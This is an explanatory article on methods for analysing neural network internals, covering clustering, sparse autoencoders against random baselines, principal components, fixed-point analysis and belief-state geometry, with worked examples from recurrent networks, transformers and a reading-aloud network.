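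### Later tests with known states

Researchers continued to assume that recurrent networks group histories by meaning, and some based methods for verifying networks on that assumption. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption on 1,950 trained recurrent networks. These included Elman's design and two later ones, LSTMs and GRUs, which add adjustable gates that control what the network remembers. The networks learned 59 regular languages, which a finite-state machine can recognise, and 15 context-free languages, which also require a stack, a store that can grow without limit. Tiňo's mirrored strings are a context-free language.

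For each hidden-unit pattern, Muškardin and colleagues knew the state that the correct machine would be in. They scored each cluster by its ambiguity:

−Σ p(q) log p(q), with logarithms to the base of the number of states

Here p(q) is the share of the cluster's patterns that belong to state q. A cluster containing only one state scores 0, and one with an equal share of every state scores 1. For a machine with four states, a cluster split evenly between two of them scores 0.5.

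They first excluded the networks for regular languages with less than 80% accuracy, which left 1,350. When k-means produced eight times as many clusters as the machine had states, every cluster was unambiguous in 58% of these networks, compared with 2.6% of those for context-free languages. More accurate networks had less ambiguous clusters for regular languages, with a correlation of −0.80, but for context-free languages the correlation was −0.01. Mean shift, another clustering method, produced only unambiguous clusters in 1,331 of the 1,350 networks for regular languages. But it often produced hundreds of clusters, and clusters that small can easily be unambiguous.

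*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, bears more directly on Kolen's argument because it followed networks through training. Ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 for the three designs, which should not have happened if the clusters owed nothing to training. The starting weights also had an influence. Muškardin and colleagues set the weights of some networks by hand to imitate the correct machine, added random noise and then trained them. The same k-means procedure gave perfect clusters in 90 of the 95 networks that reached full accuracy, well above the 58% in the larger group, although the comparison is uneven because the larger group included less accurate networks.

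The two sets of findings are compatible because languages differ in how far back their states depend on the input. In Reber's grammar, the last two letters are enough to determine the state. But a machine that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd reaches different states after 10000 and 00000, which an untrained network places close together because they end in the same four symbols. Clusters that separate such strings are much stronger evidence of learning than clusters that match the states of Reber's grammar.

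### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Most language models are now transformers, which have an architectural bias of their own. At every layer, a transformer produces a pattern of activity for each token (a word or part of a word). An operation called attention mixes each token's pattern with those of other tokens. In a simplified transformer whose weight matrices leave their inputs unchanged, this mixing draws the patterns into clusters and, after enough layers, into a single point. Patterns in transformers with random weights can move together in the same way, and training appears to counteract this.

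To analyse these patterns, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rebuild the patterns of the first. A cluster tree puts each pattern in one group at any given level, but a sparse autoencoder describes it as a sum of several parts:

z = f(W x + b)

x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Here x is the original pattern and x̂ the reconstruction. The entries of z are the activations of the autoencoder's own hidden units, known as latents, and each latent j has a direction dⱼ in the space of the original pattern. W is a table of weights, b and c are biases, and f is a function that sets most latents to zero. There are often tens of times as many latents as units in x. A common form of training minimises

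|x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

so that the reconstruction is accurate but few latents are active at once. The larger λ is, the fewer are active. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to one recognisable concept. In Hinton's terms, they are looking for a vocabulary in which a distributed code becomes local.

An autoencoder may have too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers have automated the work. One language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active, and the accuracy of the predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

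Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this method against an untrained baseline in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained autoencoders on several versions of each, including the trained model and the model before any training. In two more versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout or everywhere except in the tables that convert tokens to and from patterns. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so no word had a consistent pattern.

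They scored 100 latents for each autoencoder. The control scored close to chance, but the random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. The latents from random models, however, tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had clear descriptions. The result for random models closely resembles Kolen's. Without training, activity mainly reflects which symbol has just arrived, which is easy to describe.

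Two earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random models, one in single-layer transformers and the other in transformers trained on chess. Heap and colleagues reply that the gap was also wider for small models in their own results. They add that language may be a special case because its concepts appear rarely, while useful chess concepts need not be rare. A random network can preserve such sparse structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z, a sum of equally few directions. In further tests with artificial data, random networks made even unstructured input look sparser. Heap and colleagues do not decide whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more. They claim only that average scores cannot show whether autoencoders find anything extra in trained models.

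Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true components.

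They then trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One baseline fixed the latents' directions dⱼ at random values. Another let each direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the weights W that determine when each latent is active. The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder. "Concept detection" is how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without affecting others.

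| Version | Variation explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random W | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The one that matches full training on editing is also the least random, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned part of length 0.6. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that part to 0.31 and lowers the scores for concept detection and editing only to 0.64 and 0.68, which weakens the objection that this baseline is not very random. Across two language models and several layers, with three runs of each version, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons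 on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

Korznikov and colleagues also address the objection that latents might carry meaning in groups rather than singly. When they repeated the concept test with the five best latents together, full training beat the best baseline by only 3 to 8%. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and propose requiring any new design to clearly beat the random versions.

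## Principal components and paths through hidden-unit space

A cluster tree shows which hidden-unit patterns lie near each other, but not the order in which the network produces them. To follow that sequence, researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes hidden-unit space with a new set of axes, called principal components, ranked by how much the patterns vary along them. The full space has too many dimensions to draw, but an analyst can plot the patterns on two or three of these axes and trace the network's path by drawing a line from each pattern to the next.

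### From covariance to projection

As in clustering, the analyst freezes the weights and records the hidden-unit pattern for each input. The next step is to measure how the activations vary together. For hidden units j and k, the covariance over n patterns is

Cⱼₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢⱼ − mⱼ)(hᵢₖ − mₖ)

where hᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j in pattern i, and mⱼ is that unit's average. The covariance is positive when two units tend to rise and fall together. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance. The table of all these values is the covariance matrix C, and a principal component is a direction v that this matrix stretches or shrinks without turning:

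C v = λv

Mathematicians call v an eigenvector and λ its eigenvalue. Here λ equals the variance of the patterns along v, so the component with the largest eigenvalue ranks first. If v has length 1, a pattern's position on the component is

Σⱼ vⱼ(hⱼ − mⱼ)

Principal component analysis gives as many components as there are hidden units, all at right angles to each other. Using all of them rotates the axes and loses no information, but a plot of the first two or three leaves out any variation along the others.

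Take four patterns over two hidden units: P = (0.9, 0.7), Q = (0.7, 0.9), R = (0.3, 0.1) and S = (0.1, 0.3). Both units average 0.5. The first unit's deviations from its average are 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, so its variance is 0.10. The second unit has the same variance, and the covariance between the two is 0.08. The rows of C are therefore (0.10, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.10). Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (0.18, 0.18), so this direction is a component with an eigenvalue of 0.18. Multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (0.02, −0.02), so the other component has an eigenvalue of 0.02. Dividing both directions by √2 gives them length 1, and the positions follow:

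| Pattern | Hidden units | First component | Second component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Q | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.3, 0.1 | −0.42 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| S | 0.1, 0.3 | −0.42 | −0.14 | 0.02 |

The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, but the output unit shown in the last column, which has weights of 20 and −20 and no bias, depends entirely on the second. A plot of the first component alone would put P and Q at the same point, although the network gives them opposite answers. Like clustering, PCA does not use the outgoing weights, so some researchers later applied it to contributions, which are activations multiplied by their weights to an output unit.

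### A network for sentences within sentences

The best-known use of PCA on a simple recurrent network is in Elman's *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991). Elman's earlier network had learned word categories from sentences of two or three words. These sentences were too simple to show whether a network could also represent grammatical structure, such as one clause inside another.

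The new language had a vocabulary of 23 items, including nouns such as "boy" and "boys", verbs such as "chase" and "chases", the word "who" and a full stop. As before, each item had its own input unit, so nothing in the input showed that "boy" and "boys" were related. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" required a direct object, "see" and "hear" could take one, and "walk" and "live" could not.

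Nouns could also have relative clauses, which made both rules harder to learn. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" must agree with "dog", although "boys" and "feed" come between them. "Feed" requires an object, but its object, "dog", comes before it. Relative clauses could contain further relative clauses, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

The network had 70 hidden units in its main layer, with smaller layers that compressed the words on the way in and out. It had to predict the next word. In pilot runs, networks that met the full range of sentences from the start failed to learn, so Elman introduced the relative clauses gradually. Each phase consisted of five passes through a new set of 10,000 sentences:

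| Phase | Sentences with relative clauses | Mean length, counting the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3.46 |
| 2 | 25% | 3.92 |
| 3 | 50% | 4.38 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.02 |

Elman then froze the weights and tested the network on newly generated sentences. He compared its outputs with the true likelihoods of each next word, as he had for the earlier network. The mean cosine between the outputs and the likelihoods was 0.852, where 1 would be perfect. The standard deviation was 0.259, so some predictions were much worse than the average. The error against the likelihoods was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that activated all its outputs equally.

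Individual predictions followed the grammar. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted the main verb rather than a noun, although in a simple sentence a noun must follow "chases". After "boys who Mary", it predicted a verb that requires an object, since "boys" could be its object.

### Number, verb type and embedding

To find out how the network did this, Elman passed the training set through it, computed the 70 principal components of the hidden-unit patterns and plotted the paths of selected sentences.

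The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", neither of which was in the training data. Their paths separated at the first noun and stayed apart through "who boys chase", which is the same in both sentences. They came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affects any prediction. In the shorter pair "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the difference also disappeared after the verb.

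The first and third components together separated verbs by whether they exclude, allow or require an object. Elman plotted "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy", and found the three verbs displaced from one another in a consistent direction. Subject nouns lay in the upper right of the same plot, with object nouns below them. The fourth component separated nouns from verbs.

The first and eleventh components showed how clauses were embedded. In "boy chases boy", the path ran from the subject in the lower left to the verb, above it and further left, and then to the object near the upper middle. The path for a relative clause had roughly the same shape but was shifted left and slightly down. Its position depended on which noun the clause modified. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the path for the second relative clause was shifted further, so position also indicated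 the depth of embedding.

This pattern degraded after about three levels. The loss matters for sentences such as "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", where the network has to return to an unfinished outer clause and predict a matching verb. It matters little when each clause is complete before the next begins, but the network distinguished the levels in those sentences too, much as networks trained on Reber's grammar had kept information about the path to a state when they did not need it for prediction.

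Elman preferred such paths to cluster trees for two reasons. A tree shows only indirectly where patterns lie, and it de-emphasizes what happens as the network moves from one to another. A state may be important because of the states that can follow it rather than those it resembles. Elman compared the network to a combination lock, in which the effect of each number depends on the numbers already entered. On this account, a word moves the network from one state to the next rather than becoming a block in a mental structure. In *Language as a dynamical system*, Elman (1995) extended the idea to grammar, placing the rules in the weights that determine which movements are possible.

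### Testing the interpretation

Elman found the components by looking at plots of a few sentences. Seventy components form 2,415 pairs, and two sentences that differ in one word will differ at least slightly on most of them, so it is unsurprising that some component separates "boy" from "boys". Elman states that the embedding pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, but gives no measure of how consistently it held and no comparison with an untrained network.

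The timing of the second component is more convincing. An untrained recurrent network with small weights would steadily lose the first noun as later words arrived. Elman's network kept the difference through three intervening words and dropped it at the main verb, as the task requires.

A component's variance is a poor guide to its importance. Elman saw depth of embedding on the eleventh component, which a plot of the top two or three would have missed. In a later network that learned to read aloud, the variance was spread over many components, so a plot of the first few would leave out much of it. Similarly, in tests by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data, sparse autoencoders that accounted for most of the variation missed most of the directions that produced it.

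PCA also finds only straight directions, a limitation that Elman acknowledged. Suppose a network records the day of the week as a position around a circle. PCA needs two components to describe this single quantity, and each component alone gives the same value for different positions.

More seriously, Elman did not alter any component to see whether the predictions changed. Such an experiment would replace a hidden-unit pattern h with

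h′ = h + δv₂

where v₂ is the direction of the second component and δ is the size of the shift. After "boy who boys chase", the shift would move the pattern to the position normal for a plural subject. If the network then predicted "chase" instead of "chases", the component would be carrying the information that the network uses. If the prediction stayed the same, the component might merely accompany that information.

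In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) called Elman's earlier analysis "suggestive at best". They wanted to know how the network's solution compared with the stack that a conventional program would use to process embedded clauses. Three levels of embedding could not answer this question, because a finite-state machine with enough states can handle any fixed number of levels.

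### From the path to the map behind it

Wiles and Elman therefore chose a simpler language, in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's: ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. No finite-state machine can recognise the whole language, because it would need a different state for every possible number of a's. A network that reads the strings one symbol at a time cannot predict when the first b will come, but after that it should predict the remaining b's and then the a that begins the next string.

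They trained 20 recurrent networks, each with two hidden units, on strings with up to 11 a's, most of them short. After two million symbols of training, four networks could handle strings with 12 a's, and one could handle 18. After three million, no network could handle more than 11. Many of the networks that had found a solution lost it and predicted that the current symbol would continue. Further groups of 20 gave essentially the same results.

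Wiles and Elman found that both units oscillated, although they had expected one whose activation rose or fell steadily with each a. To explain this, they analyzed the map, the function that takes one hidden-unit pattern to the next, rather than the path. While the input stays the same, a recurrent network applies the same map at each step. A fixed point is a pattern that the map leaves unchanged. Near it, each step multiplies the pattern's deviation from the fixed point by a nearly constant factor. If the factor lies between −1 and 1, the pattern moves closer to the fixed point, and otherwise it moves away. If the factor is negative, the pattern also switches sides at each step.

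The network has one map for a and another for b. In a simplified version with one dimension, suppose that the factor is −0.5 for a and −2 for b. The pattern begins 0.8 from the fixed point for a, and when the first b arrives, the same deviation carries over to the fixed point for b:

| String | Deviation after each a | Deviation after each b |
|---|---|---|
| ab | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| aabb | −0.4, 0.2 | −0.4, 0.8 |
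| aaabbb | −0.4, 0.2, −0.1 | 0.2, −0.4, 0.8 |

An output unit that predicts a new string whenever the deviation during the b's exceeds 0.6 will be right every time. In general, a starting deviation d becomes

d × (λₐ)ⁿ × (λ_b)ⁿ = d × (λₐλ_b)ⁿ

after n a's and n b's, where λₐ and λ_b are the two factors. If their product is 1, the deviation returns to d exactly at the last b, whatever n is. Wiles and Elman compare the process to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

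With two hidden units, a matrix takes the place of the single factor. Small deviations from a fixed point h* change at each step according to

Jⱼₖ = h*ⱼ(1 − h*ⱼ)Uⱼₖ

where Uⱼₖ is the recurrent weight from unit k to unit j. The eigenvalues of J give the rates of contraction and expansion. The calculation resembles PCA, but with a crucial difference: J contains the network's weights, so it describes what the network will do to a pattern and not merely where the patterns lie.

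Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe a trained network with an attracting fixed point for *a* at (0.44, 0.03) and a repelling one for *b* at (0.05, 0.41). The largest eigenvalues at these points are −0.775 and −1.36, and their product is 1.05, where an exact match would give 1. By the approximation above, the final deviation would be about 1.5 times too large after 8 *a*'s and 8 *b*'s, and 2.3 times too large after 16 of each. At some length, the pattern will therefore cross the output boundary too early.

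A technical report from the University of California, San Diego, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), compares four networks:

| Largest n learned | Eigenvalue for a | Eigenvalue for b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.710 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two networks whose products are close to 1 generalized beyond the training strings, which had at most 11 a's. The other two did not learn the whole training set. Four networks are a small sample, and the successful pair also differed by oscillating. Oscillation may help because it puts the last two patterns on opposite sides of the fixed point. In the one-dimensional example, they are 1.2 apart, but with positive factors they would be 0.4 apart.

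Besides the rates matching, the first b must place the pattern at the right distance from the repelling point. This happens if the attracting point for a lies along the direction in which the map for b contracts, because the contraction then pulls the pattern towards the repelling point before the expansion begins. The network that reached n = 16 met both conditions. It also correctly predicted the end of strings such as aabaabbb, in which a's and b's pair up like nested brackets, although it had never trained on such strings.

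Wiles and Elman denied that their network contained a counter. They argued that nobody could read the exact count from its state during the a's, just as a snapshot of a child on a swing does not show how many times the child has swung. But in the simplified version, the deviation halves with each a, so its size does record the count, though not in equal steps. *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) instead described the solution as counting up and down. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* extended the analysis to networks that also copy and store counts.

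The result partly satisfies the requirements for decomposition. In Wiles and Elman's network, one hidden unit oscillates during the a's and the other during the b's, and whichever is active suppresses the other, so each phase of the task has its own unit. However, the same patterns hold the count and determine the next prediction, whereas a conventional stack machine keeps its memory separate from its control states.

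How far such a network can count depends on precision. With an eigenvalue of −0.775, 49 a's would shrink a deviation to about four millionths of its size, and slight noise would wipe out the count. With an eigenvalue of −0.95, about 8% of the deviation would remain. Counting far is therefore easier with eigenvalues close to −1. But Wiles and colleagues explain that at −1 a fixed point changes from attracting to repelling, and small adjustments to the weights have drastic effects. Backpropagation becomes unstable there, which explains why networks kept losing the solution. A different training method, which made random changes and kept only those that improved the predictions, was stable and reached n = 49.

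Wiles and Elman extended their network to n = 85 by slightly adjusting its recurrent weights by hand. The network still did not handle every possible n, but the improvement shows that its failures at greater lengths came from imprecise weights and not from the kind of solution it used. Elman's earlier plots of embedded clauses had offered no comparable way to predict where his network would fail or to repair it.

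### Searching for fixed points in larger networks

With two hidden units, an analyst can find the fixed points by drawing the maps. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a general method for larger networks. If F(x) is the rate and direction in which the network's state x is changing, the method searches for states that minimise

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

At a fixed point, q is zero. The search starts from many states that the network visits while performing its task. It can find saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. An analyst who only ran the network until it settled would miss these. The search also finds slow points, where q is small but not zero, which a network can use as temporary memories.

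Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three independent bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. They searched the trained network for fixed points and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Most of the others were saddle points between the stable points, each with a single unstable direction.

To test whether the network used a saddle point to switch memories, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of an input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the state passed closer to the saddle point, until it crossed over and settled at the new memory. They used principal components only to draw the results. The first three components showed the eight memories clearly, but the input pulses moved the state along other directions, so a plot of those three would have hidden what caused each switch.

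In another test, a network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two input pulses. Sussillo and Barak replaced the full network with a series of linear approximations, each taken at the nearest slow point. When a new pulse arrived, the network had to store its value and move the previous value into second place. The approximations reproduced these two operations with mean squared errors of 0.0067 and 0.074. This is a far stricter test than looking at a path, because approximations that omitted something important would have given the wrong values. The tasks were deliberately simple, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

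### Belief states in transformers

Researchers now look for geometric structure in transformers as well, often with a prediction of what they should find. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best hold a belief state, a list η of the probabilities that the model is in each hidden state. After a symbol x, the belief becomes

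η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

where T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of producing x while moving from one given state to another. The **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples repeats a three-step cycle: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle and sees 01 knows that the random bit is next. After 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but the observer's beliefs about the position in the cycle differ, and so do the predictions for later symbols. States 1 and 3 of Reber's grammar posed a similar problem for recurrent networks.

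With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one model with three symbols, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's residual stream, the pattern of activity that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find the plane within its 64 dimensions that best matched the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in this plane.

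In regression, unlike PCA, the analyst chooses a target in advance and tests whether the hidden-unit patterns predict it. This avoids relying on variance, but makes it easier to find what one expects. Shai and colleagues therefore fitted the regression to 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, which addresses the objection raised against the cluster trees of recurrent networks.

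They also used a sequence of two random bits followed by their XOR, like the one in Elman's first test of a simple recurrent network. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. No single layer represented all 36 states well, but the layers together did. Distances between the transformer's patterns matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) far better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

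These results show that the transformer represents the beliefs, but they don't show that it uses them. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether it updates its beliefs as the equation requires. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. One follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), proposes that the attention mechanism restricts how a transformer can update its beliefs and so alters the ideal geometry.

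Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, used PCA to choose between two predictions. They combined five independent processes, each with three dimensions of hidden state, into a single stream with a vocabulary of 432 symbols, which did not reveal the five parts. A transformer that tracked every combination of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, with 135 of them accounting for 95% of the variance. One that tracked each process separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance fell to about 10. Models with 480 dimensions, more than enough for all 242, gave similar results.

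Variance is informative here because the theory specified in advance how many components each method would need. Each of the five processes also had its own set of directions, at right angles to the others. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, these sets are candidate components of the system, although each is spread over many units. The experiment locates the five parts but does not test whether altering one changes only the matching predictions.

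When a language model is trained on ordinary text, there are no correct beliefs to compare with. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes in the language model Gemma-2-9B by grouping related latents from a sparse autoencoder, and found 13 candidates. If a shape represents a belief, a position inside it should predict the next word better than any single latent does. Five candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed either version.

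Levinson also pushed the model's activity towards one corner of a shape and checked whether the text that followed changed as expected. The best candidate scored 0.419 and seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for "I", "you" and "they". Most of the other candidates scored about the same as the random groups, which ranged from 0.150 to 0.358. Even the best candidate passed the prediction test only near its corners. In the interior, where a belief would be a mixture of possibilities, a single latent predicted better than the position did.

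## Five methods compared on one network that reads aloud

*Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* (John Bullinaria, 1997) applied clustering, PCA and three other methods to a single network. The comparison shows how much clustering and PCA lose by ignoring the output weights. The network turned written English words into speech sounds and pronounced every word in its training set correctly, so if a method grouped a word with words that have a different vowel sound, it was missing something the network had learned.

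### The network

The network was a variant of NETtalk. Its window covered 13 letters instead of seven, with 26 input units for each position. It had a separate output unit for each of 38 phonemes, the distinct sounds of English, in place of NETtalk's articulatory features. It had two sets of these output units because one letter can stand for two phonemes, as "x" does in "box".

NETtalk required someone to align letters and sounds by hand before training. For each word, Bullinaria's network compared its current output with every possible alignment and trained on the closest one. The training set of 2,998 one-syllable words contained 12,744 letters, each of which produced a hidden-unit pattern. After training, the network pronounced 98.8% of 166 made-up words correctly.

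The network had 300 hidden units, although about 30 would have been enough. Bullinaria wanted to simulate the effects of brain damage on reading, which required a network that could lose any single unit with little harm.

### Trees, components and maps

Bullinaria first clustered the average patterns for the 65 main letter-to-sound correspondences. Vowels, consonants and silent letters formed separate groups, much as they had in NETtalk. The output code cannot explain the grouping this time, because all the phoneme codes were equally different from one another.

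The tree for 72 individual words containing "i" was less accurate. It had one main branch for the long "i" of "pint" and one for the short "i" of "give", but it placed "give" with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint". Words ending in "-ind", such as "bind", were also in the wrong branch. The tree reflected the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, but not the exceptions, which the network had also learned. The distances between these words were similar (mean 3.8, standard deviation 0.8), so small differences decided which words joined first. With only 30 hidden units, the exceptions still fell in the wrong clusters.

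PCA's first two components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but many exceptions were again in the wrong place. The first three components accounted for 9.6%, 7.8% and 6.7% of the variance, so a plot of all three would omit about three-quarters of it. With 30 hidden units, the first three still accounted for only 38%.

The third method, multidimensional scaling, places the patterns on a map so that the order of the distances between them, from shortest to longest, matches the order in hidden-unit space as closely as possible. It starts from an arrangement such as a PCA plot and repeatedly moves the points slightly to improve the match. Because it can get stuck in a poor arrangement, analysts usually try several starting arrangements and keep the best result.

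For example, the four patterns used earlier to illustrate clustering can be placed along a line:

| Pair | Original distance | Distance with A, B, C and D at 0, 0.20, 0.42 and 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B–C | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| C–D | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A–C | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| B–D | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| A–D | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Some distances have changed but their order has not, so the rank correlation, which compares only order, is 1. For Bullinaria's 65 averages, the rank correlation was 0.50 on a line, 0.82 on a flat map and 0.88 in three dimensions. The first two principal components reached only 0.56. On a map of individual words, the correlation was 0.90, against 0.83 for PCA, and the exceptions tended to lie at the edges of clusters. With more words the correlation fell, and the map often separated words that clustering had shown to be close together.

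### Discriminant analysis and random groups

Unlike the previous methods, discriminant analysis uses information about what the network is supposed to distinguish. The analyst divides the patterns into groups, such as long-"i" and short-"i" words, and looks for the direction V that best separates them. As in PCA, each pattern has a position along the direction, here Σⱼ Vⱼhⱼ. The variance of these positions, S, is the sum of the variance between the group averages, B, and the variance within the groups, W. The best V maximizes B/S. This ratio is 1 if all the members of each group share a single position, and 0 if the group averages coincide.

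With 160 words, Bullinaria obtained a ratio of 1.0000. He got the same ratio after assigning the words to two groups at random, because V contains 300 adjustable numbers. Requiring every word in one group to have position 1 and every word in the other to have position 0 gives 160 equations in those 300 unknowns, which normally have a solution whatever the groups are.

With all 511 "i" patterns in the training data, the ratio was 0.98 for the true groups and 0.61 for random ones. For n patterns and d hidden units, the average ratio for random groups is d/(n − 1) if the patterns vary in all d dimensions. Here that is 300/510, or 0.59, so 0.61 is about what chance would produce. The direction for the true groups also failed on new words that the network pronounced correctly.

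Bullinaria therefore generated 14,766 words and non-words. The ratio for the true groups was now 0.83, but 6,282 of the items lay where the two groups overlapped. Discriminant analysis favors compact groups, but the network can produce the right outputs without them. A total input of 5 gives an output of 0.993, so raising the total to 25 barely changes the output but spreads the group out considerably.

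To remove the overlap, Bullinaria repeatedly adjusted V, adding or subtracting a small multiple of each misclassified pattern. The new direction classified all 14,766 items correctly, but the items close to its boundary were not the ones with the least certain outputs. The same procedure could also separate random groups. Bullinaria's earlier account of the work, *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994), specifies that these groups consisted of the training patterns, not the larger set.

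A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains why this was possible. For p points in general position in N dimensions, an approximation in the lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* is equivalent to

share of random groupings that are separable ≈ Φ((2N − p)/√p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The share is one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and it changes quickly on either side:

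| Hidden units | Points | Share separable |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 511 | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 14,766 | Practically zero |
| 30 | 511 | Practically zero |

Real hidden-unit patterns are less scattered than the theorem assumes, but the prediction agrees with Bullinaria's finding that with 30 hidden units he could no longer separate the random groups.

### The network's own directions

Bullinaria's fifth method, output-weight projection, uses directions the network already contains instead of fitting new ones. The direction for each phoneme is given by the weights from the hidden units to that phoneme's output unit. A pattern's position along phoneme k's direction is the total input to that output unit, cₖ + Σⱼ vₖⱼhⱼ. The 38 directions were nearly at right angles to one another, averaging 84 degrees, so Bullinaria could plot them in pairs. In the plot for long and short "i", each word lay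 on the correct side. The words nearest the boundaries were exceptions such as "pint", regular words with irregular neighbours such as "hive", words with two pronunciations such as "wind", and oddly spelled words such as "sieve".

Subtracting the short-"i" weights from the long-"i" weights gives the direction that the network uses to choose between the two sounds. Its B/S ratio was only 0.72, lower than the 0.83 from discriminant analysis, so the direction with the better score was not the one the network used. Bullinaria measured the angles between the network's direction and the fitted ones:

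| Fitted direction | 300 hidden units | 30 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant analysis | 113° | 24° |
| Adjusted to remove the overlap | 63° | 3° |

Reversing a direction does not change how it divides the groups, so an angle of 113 degrees is equivalent to one of 67. Cover's result rules out fitting an arbitrary grouping of 14,766 items with 300 units, so memorisation cannot explain the adjusted direction's fit. That direction still differed greatly from the network's own.

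Spare hidden units make this possible because they can duplicate information. Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation, but the output unit has a weight of 10 from the first and 0 from the second. A direction based only on the second unit classifies every input correctly, even though that unit has no effect on the output and the direction is at 90 degrees to the network's own. With 30 hidden units there is much less duplication, so a direction that classifies the words correctly has to lie close to the one the network uses.

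Output-weight projection is always consistent with the network's answers, partly because it adds so little to them. Anyone who knows an output y can calculate the same total input as ln(y/(1 − y)) without looking at the hidden units. The plots show what the hidden layer contributes to the output, but not how the layer computes it.

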